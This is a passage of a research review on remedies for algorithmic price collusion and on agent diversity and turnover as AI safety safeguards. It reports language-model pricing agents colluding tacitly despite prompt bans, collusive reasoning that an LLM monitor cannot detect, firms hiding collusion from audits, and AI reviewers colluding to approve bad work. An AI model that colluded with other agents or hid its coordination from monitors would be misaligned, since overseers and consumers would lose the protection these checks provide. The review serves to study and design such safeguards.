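
The settlement may also lead to more variety among vendors. The US Department of Justice had alleged that RealPage's huge store of landlords' data kept out competitors that did not collect such data, and it hopes that restricting how RealPage uses the data will help other software compete. If landlords in one city then bought from several vendors, each vendor could align rents across only a smaller share of the market, whether or not mixing programs disrupts learned coordination.

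The training limits change what data RealPage's models can learn from. *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the Department's terms, which cover the age and local detail of the data. These limits are different from a reset, which would aim to break up a pattern that two sellers' programs had learned together. RealPage's models instead predict what tenants will do.

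The CMA comes closest to endorsing diversity when it cites Keppo and colleagues as finding that more agents, and more diverse ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. That summary overstates the results, because the clearest reductions came from making one seller short-sighted or giving it less data. An authority could not achieve either by encouraging firms to use different vendors.

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends making it easier to switch agents, which would probably increase turnover but could raise or lower prices. The authority wants users to be able to take their data with them so that they are not tied to one provider. If a seller moved its pricing agent's notes and price history to a new model in the same way, the new agent would not be a newcomer. In Cahyono's checking game, agents that kept their full record mostly continued to collude. Portable data is clearly good for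 competition in the case of shopping assistants, but with pricing agents it could keep a high price in place when a seller changes vendors.

The CMA's market investigations look like the most suitable of these powers for ordering turnover, since they do not depend on proving an agreement. The authority would still have to decide what to erase and how often, and existing tests offer little guidance on either. Q-learners that reprice often can restore high prices within months of a change of partner, and in Cahyono's small pricing test, replacing language-model sellers raised prices.

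## Audits, platform rules and other remedies researchers propose

Most official measures don't cover high prices that arise without an agreement, so researchers have proposed other remedies. Some would ban or test pricing programs. Others would change the market the programs operate in, or the profit from charging a high price.

### Banning rules that punish price cuts

The economist Joseph Harrington argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that US law doesn't cover collusion by programs that choose their pricing rules without human intervention. He proposes prohibiting any pricing rule that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting its price. According to a press account of his proposal, *Is artificial intelligence the future of the cartel?* (2016), firms would have to check their pricing software for illegal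 rules, and the law could stop suppliers from developing software that contains them.

An authority can't inspect a manager's mind, but it could read a program's code or run the program in a simulated market. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that either would work well. The code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour, and a simulation can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program will meet. A firm could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions.

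In experiments on changing partners, trained Q-learners mostly stop colluding at first when paired with a program they did not train with. An authority that tested one firm's program against a rival program it chose itself might therefore see little collusion, even if the firm's program regularly colludes with its usual partner. The authority would need to test the two firms' programs together.

Even then, much of the response to a price cut may be ordinary competition, and Arslan and colleagues note that a defendant could argue this. Many language-model sellers respond to price cuts too weakly for the ban to apply.

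The ban also misses high prices that don't depend on a threat of punishment. When Arslan and colleagues hid rivals' prices, sellers with a lasting partner settled at 1.66 on average. If both sellers charge 1.66 and one cuts its price to 1.57, its profit rises from 0.292 to 0.304, while its rival, which can't see the cut, stays at 1.66. A test for punishment finds nothing here, but a test for missed profit flags the original price because the seller could have earned more by charging less.

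### Auditing missed profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test of this second kind. It measures swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, and works roughly as follows:

1. In every round, the program records how likely it was to charge each price, which price it charged and how much it sold. It has to try other prices now and then so that the record covers them.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have earned. If the program had a 2 percent chance of charging 1.66 in each round, every round in which it did so counts as 50.
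3. For each price the program used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the same rounds. The average gain per round is the calibrated regret.
4. The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so it repeats the calculation for a range of costs. The program passes if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost.

Suppose two sellers in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price of 1.925 nearly all the time. With a unit cost of 1, each earns 0.338 per round, but would have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.925. The difference, about 0.07 per round, is each seller's regret, and it is large enough for the seller to fail the audit.

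The result changes if the auditor knows little about costs. A seller with a unit cost of 1.53 would earn the most by matching a rival's price of 1.925, so an auditor that couldn't rule out this cost would have to pass both sellers. If it knew the cost was at most 1.10, the highest price both could charge without regret would be about 1.56, much closer to the Nash price of 1.47.

Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can pass an audit by acting as though their costs were higher, or by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. They consider this consistent with the law, since a regulator can't know what a seller was thinking. They suggest that when a seller reports its costs to a platform that recommends a pricing algorithm, the platform could require the algorithm to set prices based on those costs.

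*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) presents a later version of the audit that handles gaps in the sales record. Several demand patterns may fit the same data, so the auditor uses the highest regret that any of them allows. Sellers can still pass this audit by pretending to have higher costs.

US courts have long been reluctant to punish tacit collusion, partly because they can't easily order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. The audit helps with this problem by allowing a firm to charge any price that was profitable given what its rivals actually charged. A seller that keeps its price high only because it fears a price war would fail the audit, since the calculation leaves out future retaliation.

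The audit also suits markets in which partners change. A seller can keep its regret low whoever its rival is, and the data come from the real market instead of a simulation. However, a program may fail the audit for reasons other than collusion. When Arslan and colleagues rematched agents with hidden prices, an unanswered price cut would have been profitable in 60 percent of tests, although the agents' average Δ was only about 0.23. A Q-learner also makes costly mistakes while it relearns after being matched with a new rival. Treating every failure as collusion could discourage firms from changing their software.

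Low regret by one seller doesn't guarantee low prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that an entrant can keep prices close to the monopoly level against an incumbent with no swap regret. The incumbent would pass an audit for regret, but the entrant would fail because it earns about 0.37 per round in the simple market and could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the incumbent. An authority would therefore have to audit both sellers. It would also have to require low swap regret, because Hartline and colleagues show that a rival can manipulate a seller that meets only the weaker no-regret standard into charging high prices.

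### Rewarding price cuts on a platform

An online marketplace can make undercutting more attractive by deciding which sellers its customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. An earlier version (2020) calls the simpler rule price-directed prominence and also describes a dynamic form of it.

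In theory, these platform rules can help customers a lot, even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. Simple rules did less well in simulations with Q-learners. Johnson and colleagues found that customers and the platform could both gain, but that this may require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Those rules led to low prices because they stopped the algorithms from dividing the profit by taking turns winning customers.

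Suppose that a platform in the standard duopoly shows customers only the cheaper seller, and picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 0.276 on average, and a seller that undercuts slightly earns about 0.55. Competition could then push the price down to cost, although this simple rule can fail. At cost, consumer surplus would be about 1.00, compared with 0.72 at the ordinary Nash price.

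But two patient sellers could also stay at 1.80. Under grim trigger, undercutting doubles a seller's profit for one period and then leads to a price war with no profit, so it isn't profitable overall if δ is at least 0.5, and the usual value is 0.95. Consumer surplus would then be 0.29, below the 0.33 at the ordinary monopoly price, because customers see only one of the two products. A platform could use a less crude rule, but any rule that hides products would harm customers somewhat in this way.

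Changing partners shouldn't weaken a platform rule that steers extra customers to sellers who cut prices, since a price cut brings those customers whoever the rival is. The extra customers may also help learning sellers discover that undercutting is profitable. The main obstacle is that sellers may resent unequal treatment, particularly if the platform sells its own products.

### Rematching sellers

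Arslan and colleagues describe rematching, or changing who competes with whom, as a tool for platforms that assign counterparties. For example, a freight platform that invites two carriers to quote for each job could choose a different pair each time. Petrol stations compete with the stations nearby, so a regulator cannot rematch them. An online shop that displays every seller of a product on one page also has little to rematch unless it hides some of them.

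Platforms that can rematch sellers may not have to do so often, since occasional changes of partner lowered profits as much as constant ones in the experiment. But rematching could make matches worse, which Arslan and colleagues didn't model. The freight platform, for example, might have to invite a carrier that is further away or doesn't know the route. Their consumer surplus figures give a rough idea of how much worse matches could get before customers lost out. Late in training, surplus was 0.09 higher with rematching when prices were hidden and 0.03 higher when they were visible. If prices stayed the same, these gains would disappear once worse matches made the average product worth about 0.10 less to customers when prices were hidden, or 0.03 less when they were visible. The unit cost in this market is 1, so even a slightly worse match could cancel the benefit when sellers see each other's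 prices.

When prices are visible, the benefit of rematching also shrinks as training continues. Rematching therefore looks most useful on a platform that assigns rivals, can keep their prices private and has many sellers that could serve a customer about equally well. It is less promising for language-model sellers, since two of the model families that Arslan and colleagues tested set high prices even with a new partner every round.

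### Telling language models not to collude

The easiest remedy for a language-model agent is an instruction in the prompt, which is one of the steps the CMA suggests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with outside enforcement in their quantity-setting market. They ran each condition 90 times, across three pairs of agents that used the same model and three that used different models.

In one condition, each firm's prompt contained a ban on collusion and market division. In another, a separate program monitored the market for signs of coordination, such as firms changing output together or each concentrating on one good. The program first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally could suspend it from the market. Firms that competed again could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every prompt included the firm's current status.

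| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Monitoring lowered the score for all six pairings, including the mixed ones, but it required frequent intervention. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one action in 81 of the 90 runs.

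The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program penalised firms partly for concentration and specialisation, which also determine the collusion score. The firms could have learned to avoid both while still restricting output. Total profit fell by only 16 percent, and the fines themselves may account for some of that.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference between the two remedies with a condition. If collusion adds a profit of G per round and has a chance p of drawing a sanction of size S, it is no longer profitable when pS is at least G. With a one-in-four chance of a sanction, the sanction must be at least four times the gain. A written ban has no sanction, so pS is zero. The 10-point penalty in Cahyono's checking game also failed to meet this condition.

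Outside enforcement should be more likely to keep working after a firm changes agents than an instruction that depends on memory, because the new agent would read the firm's status in its first prompt. The record of violations has to be tied to the firm, or the firm could clear it by installing a new agent.

### Damages and an extra seller

Garra tested three remedies in the standard pricing market with DeepSeek-V3.1, using Fish and colleagues' two prompts and seven runs for each combination. The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit. These damages were the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, which depended on how far market prices exceeded the Nash price. The agents saw the lower profit but not the formula. The third remedy added a seller that picked random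 prices around the old Nash price of 1.47.

| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, volume prompt | Nash price | Profit-prompt runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The warning helped with the profit prompt, though prices in most of those runs stayed above the Nash price. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents responded to prompts that told them to avoid collusion, so the effect of such instructions seems to depend on the model and the wording.

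Expected damages brought prices close to the Nash level, and Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had noticed the penalties. A real authority would struggle to copy this because it would have to estimate the Nash price and adjust every seller's profit in every period. Actual fines are rare and large, and an agent that sees only its last 100 periods might never encounter one.

Adding a random seller had the largest effect, partly because a third competitor lowers prices anyway. Garra acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of extra competition from any disruption of the original pair. Prices below the Nash level may not be a sensible target, and someone would have to run the extra business. Adding a seller also differs from replacing one, because the two original agents kept facing each other.

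### Certifying agents before they set prices

The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring agents that reason in writing before they act to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. A firm would have to show that its agent doesn't undermine competition.

The case for certification rests on experiments with DeepSeek-R1 agents in the standard pricing market. The agents tended to collude tacitly even when their prompts told them not to. The researchers could also steer an agent's written reasoning toward very collusive or very competitive behaviour, and another language model couldn't detect the difference from the text. An investigator might therefore find no evidence of collusion in the firm's instructions or the agent's reasoning. The paper reports early evidence that steering can make agents compete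 in more than one setting, but a full certification test doesn't exist yet.

One objection is that banning machines from matching rivals' high prices would be a double standard, because people may legally do the same. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is difficult for people and almost impossible to prevent. The laboratory evidence gives this argument only limited support, since people often cooperated at least as much as Q-learners in simple two-choice games.

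Another objection is that agents tested in a small, closed market may behave differently when they face new competitors. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that the same criticism applies to every simulation, and that real markets often have stable competitors, which make collusion easier. This defends the use of experiments, but a certificate could still be unreliable if an agent's behavior changes after testing. Luo and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent could pass with an empty memory and collude a month later, once it had a history of cooperation.

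A useful certificate would have to cover an agent's model, prompt and memory together, and be based on tests against several kinds of partner, including copies of the same agent. Firms would need a new certificate whenever they changed the model, prompt or memory. After release, a regret audit could check how the agent behaves when its history and rivals differ from those in the tests.

### The remedies compared

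| Remedy | What it changes | Supporting evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reward-punishment rules | Which pricing rules are legal | Some trained Q-learners make single price cuts unprofitable | Misses high prices without threats, and can mistake competition for punishment |
| Regret audit | Which pricing records are acceptable | Theory: prices become competitive if both sellers have low swap regret | Sellers can pass by acting as if their costs were higher, and one low-regret seller isn't enough |
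| Extra exposure for price cuts | What a seller gains by undercutting | Theory and simulations with Q-learners | Simple rules may not be enough, and hiding products can hurt customers |
| Rematching | Who competes with whom | Randomised experiment: Δ was 0.27 lower than with a lasting partner | Impossible where location fixes the rival; the effect fades with visible prices; matches may be worse |
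| Instruction not to collude | The agent's prompt | Lowered prices in some tests | No reliable effect in 90 runs with a written ban |
| Monitoring and fines | The profit from visible signs of collusion | Severe collusion fell from 50 to 6 percent of runs | Agents may learn to avoid the signals and still restrict output |
| Expected damages | The profit from a high price | Average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51 in seven runs | The authority must know the competitive price and act in every period |
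| Random extra seller | The number of competitors | Average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33 in seven runs | Someone must run a real business, and prices may fall too far |
| Certification | Which agents may set prices | Agents colluded despite instructions, and their reasoning didn't reveal it | No full test exists, and behaviour may change with a new prompt, memory or partner |

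## Diversity and turnover as safeguards outside pricing

People sometimes need AI agents not to cooperate outside markets, too. For example, a company may have one agent write code and another check it, or ask several models for independent advice. Mixing or replacing the agents may be a safeguard, since agents that differ or are newly paired should be less able to coordinate. This is a serious argument, but few researchers have tested it directly.

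### Drexler's argument for diverse systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people could get trustworthy answers from extremely capable AI systems without trusting any one of them, by having some systems propose answers and others look for mistakes or deception. The usual objection is that the systems would collude against the people relying on them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he replies that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers can choose the conditions.

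The table lists these conditions next to the closest evidence from the experiments and theory on pricing.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Closest evidence from pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Δ among Q-learners fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.56 with four |
| Collusion works even if some agents defect | Collusion fails unless every agent joins | In theory, one seller pricing by hand holds a ten-seller market to a third of the monopoly price, if its rivals don't adapt |
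| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Frozen Q-learners lost most of their extra profit with strangers, but mixing vendors had no consistent effect |
| Free communication | Few channels | Sellers reached high prices without any messages |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, limited observation | Hiding rival prices lowered Δ only from 0.67 to 0.53 for sellers that kept one partner |
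| Shared knowledge of these conditions | No shared knowledge | Q-learners reached 0.85 without knowing that a rival existed |

Pricing only partly tests Drexler's argument, because he is concerned with systems that set out to deceive, which would need to agree on what to say. The Q-learners coordinated without a plan, so a design that stops a conspiracy may still allow unplanned coordination.

The argument for diversity is most convincing when a single critic can expose the others. Suppose a false answer gets through only if five critics all stay silent, and each is 70 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, all five stay silent 17 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the figure is 70 percent, and more copies do not lower it. Adding critics therefore helps only if they really differ and someone acts on a lone objection.

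Drexler also favours giving fixed models one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. This is the extreme case of turnover, because every problem goes to a newcomer. It removes the threat of retaliation and leaves no time for habits to form. However, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how similar agents might cooperate even in a single meeting. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice it does, and cooperate for that reason.

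Some decision theorists defend treating one's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, even if the two have never met and will not meet again. In the investment game between Alice and Bob, keeping the money pays $0.20 more than investing it, whatever the other player does. An agent that reasoned this way would still invest if it thought the chance of the other player making the same choice was above 56 percent. Diversity should weaken the effect, since an agent has less reason to expect a different model to choose as it does.

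Critics doubt that any such design would hold for systems much more capable than the people who built it. If all the systems would gain by cooperating, they might find a way to do so that nobody had thought to block. Drexler sees no good basis for assuming that collusion is inevitable. Neither side has much evidence, and Hammond and colleagues report very few studies of whether safety methods that rely on several AI systems can withstand collusion.

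### Shared goals and shared faults

In a cartel, each seller could gain by undercutting the others, and a newcomer may do so. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents can also collude when their interests don't conflict. If two agents both benefit from approving bad work, neither has a reason to reject it, and replacing one with another agent that has the same goal doesn't solve the problem. Paying the checking agent only for the faults it finds would probably help more than switching to one from a different vendor.

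Agents can also fail together without cooperating. Leading models are so expensive to develop that many agents will probably run on a few similar ones, and Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents will share weaknesses and biases. They suggest using more varied models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates matter for turnover because updating every agent at once replaces them all with copies of the same new agent.

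### How much models from different vendors differ

Using models from several vendors adds less variety than it seems to if the models were trained on much the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data could explain this, as could similar fine-tuning on human feedback or similar architectures. For some questions, the training data may also have included the answers.

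Forecasters with nothing in common could produce these correlations, so they are not strong evidence that the models are alike. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose the questions are coin flips, and two forecasters' probabilities vary independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance is then 0.25 for the outcome and 0.04 for each forecast. The correlation between the errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any of those measured.

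*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some expected level of agreement. Many models may get the same question wrong just because it is hard. Conclusions can change drastically depending on that baseline and on which models are compared.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that reviewers built on different models can still have the same blind spots, so they may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way. Organisations may also not choose variety on their own. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because its failures are correlated.

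Models from different vendors can treat their partners very differently. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which generations of agents played a repeated game where cooperation was costly to the individual. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. Switching vendors can therefore make an agent more or less cooperative, and an operator would have to test the new model to know which.

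### Finding the same choice without communicating

Two agents that cannot communicate may still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one task, players chose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, and earned points only if they chose the same time as their partner.

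The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random guessing gives about 1, matching half the time gives 2.5, and perfect agreement gives 5. Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinated substantially better when they all came from the same family. On the Nottingham questions, with instructions to match a partner, Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

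Models of the same family will almost unavoidably match each other's choices more often than they match those of other models. If one model always answers Saturday and another always answers Sunday, each always matches its own copies and never matches the other model. Pooling models with different habits cannot raise the average chance of a match. The value of diversity as a safeguard depends on how large this gap is and whether it lasts.

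One extra instruction can make different models give similar answers. On the question about times, the models mostly split between two answers. Aharon and colleagues then told each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, and told it to decide as a person from there would. Nearly all the models chose Saturday night, and the score reached 4.74, which means two answers matched about 95 percent of the time. An operator who gives the same detailed prompt to agents from different vendors may therefore remove much of the variety in their answers.

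Models also relied on accidental cues. They often picked the first option on the list, assuming another model would do the same. An operator could remove this cue by showing each agent the options in a different order, without replacing any agent.

In these games, matching harms no one, and neither player can profit by breaking the match. The games are good evidence that agents can find a common choice, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would stick to it when one could gain by deviating.

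### Training agents to work with strangers

Researchers who want agents to work together usefully treat an agent's failure to coordinate with new partners as a fault to fix. Their methods could also help agents keep coordinating in harmful ways when their partners change.

In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a method called other-play. Suppose two agents earn money only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine pay $1.00 and the tenth pays $0.90. Two agents that train together will usually settle on one of the $1.00 levers, but only its label distinguishes it from the other eight, so a stranger will probably have settled on a different one. If two strangers each choose one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn $0.11 on average.

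Other-play trains an agent as if its partner might have swapped the labels of interchangeable options. The agent learns to pull the $0.90 lever because it is the only one both agents can identify regardless of the labels. Two agents trained separately this way earn $0.90 when paired.

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a varied pool of training partners. The pool includes copies of the partners saved early in their training, when they were still unskilled. The final agent trains with the whole pool, so it has to learn to work with whichever partner it meets.

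An agent trained by either method depends much less on habits it shares with one partner. If its reward favoured harmful coordination, it might learn to coordinate harmfully with partners it had never met. Variety during training would then promote harmful coordination, whereas Arslan and colleagues found that rematching lowered prices. The difference may come from what the agents can learn. The pricing agents used small tables with no record of who their partner was, but a language model can read the history of play and adjust to each partner.

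This is still more a possibility than a finding. Hammond and colleagues note that most research on working with unfamiliar partners uses fairly simple games in which all the agents want the same thing. Coordinating with a stranger is harder when the stranger could profit by betraying you. But developers have a strong commercial reason to make agents better at working with unfamiliar partners, and *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that they already train agents to coordinate on coding tasks too large for one agent.

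### When turnover should help

Biologists have proposed a similar safeguard in genetics. Each of a parent's two versions of a gene normally reaches about half of the offspring. Some pairs of genes reach more than half because one gene destroys sperm that lack a protective version of the other. David Haig and Alan Grafen argued in 1991 that recombination, which reshuffles the genes on paired chromosomes, helps defend against this by separating the two. Without the protective version, the destructive gene destroys the sperm that carry it. Recombination would not defend against a single gene that could reach more than half of the offspring without a partner.

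Suppose that a harm requires two agents to take part, and an operator replaces one of them. Let a be the probability that the remaining agent continues to take part, and b the probability that the new agent joins in. If they decide independently, the harm continues with probability a × b.

The value of a depends on how closely the conduct was tied to the old partner. It is low for frozen Q-learners but was often high for the language-model agents in Cahyono's checking game. The value of b depends on what the newcomer knows and can gain, which is why joint rule-breaking formed again in that game only while the reward continued.

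Turnover should therefore work best if the conduct depends on a particular partner, newcomers do not inherit the record, and the incentive is gone. If it does not depend on the partner, meeting the other two conditions can still end the joint harm, but the remaining agent may continue its part alone.

A new agent with no memory of earlier decisions may still learn about them from shared notes, logs or a prompt that an earlier agent helped to write. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, later agents could inherit successful strategies, and cooperation among Claude agents lasted from one generation to the next. The Claude agents may have cooperated for reasons other than inheritance, but a harmful practice could be passed on in the same way.

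### What turnover costs

If the incentive remains, turnover can only limit how long harmful coordination lasts, and it also interrupts useful cooperation. Suppose an operator replaces both agents every ten episodes, and a new pair needs two episodes to learn to work well together. If harmful coordination takes six episodes to form, as it did on average with GPT-6-Luna in Cahyono's checking game, four of the ten episodes are harmful and eight have good teamwork. If it takes three episodes, as with DeepSeek, seven are harmful. Replacing the agents every three episodes would prevent the harm but leave only one episode in three with good teamwork.

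Frequent turnover is worthwhile mainly when harmful coordination takes much longer to form than useful cooperation. Each replacement also discards what the old agent learned about the task itself, as when a firm rotates experienced staff. In some jobs, a new agent's mistakes could do more damage than the coordination the operator wanted to prevent.

Turnover also makes it harder to establish who was responsible for a fault. Investigators may discover the fault only after several agents have worked on the same project, and if the operator has erased the agents' memories without keeping a copy, much of the evidence is gone. Hammond and colleagues suggest tamper-evident logs and permanent identifiers for agents, which would help investigators trace suspicious behaviour.

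They also suggest that identifiers could help agents trust each other, but this use conflicts with relying on turnover as a safeguard. If agents can look up a new partner's past, the identifiers work like Kandori's labels and can sustain cooperation among strangers, whether or not that cooperation harms others. An operator who relies on turnover would need to let investigators, but not agents, read the identifiers and logs, and would lose some useful trust between agents.
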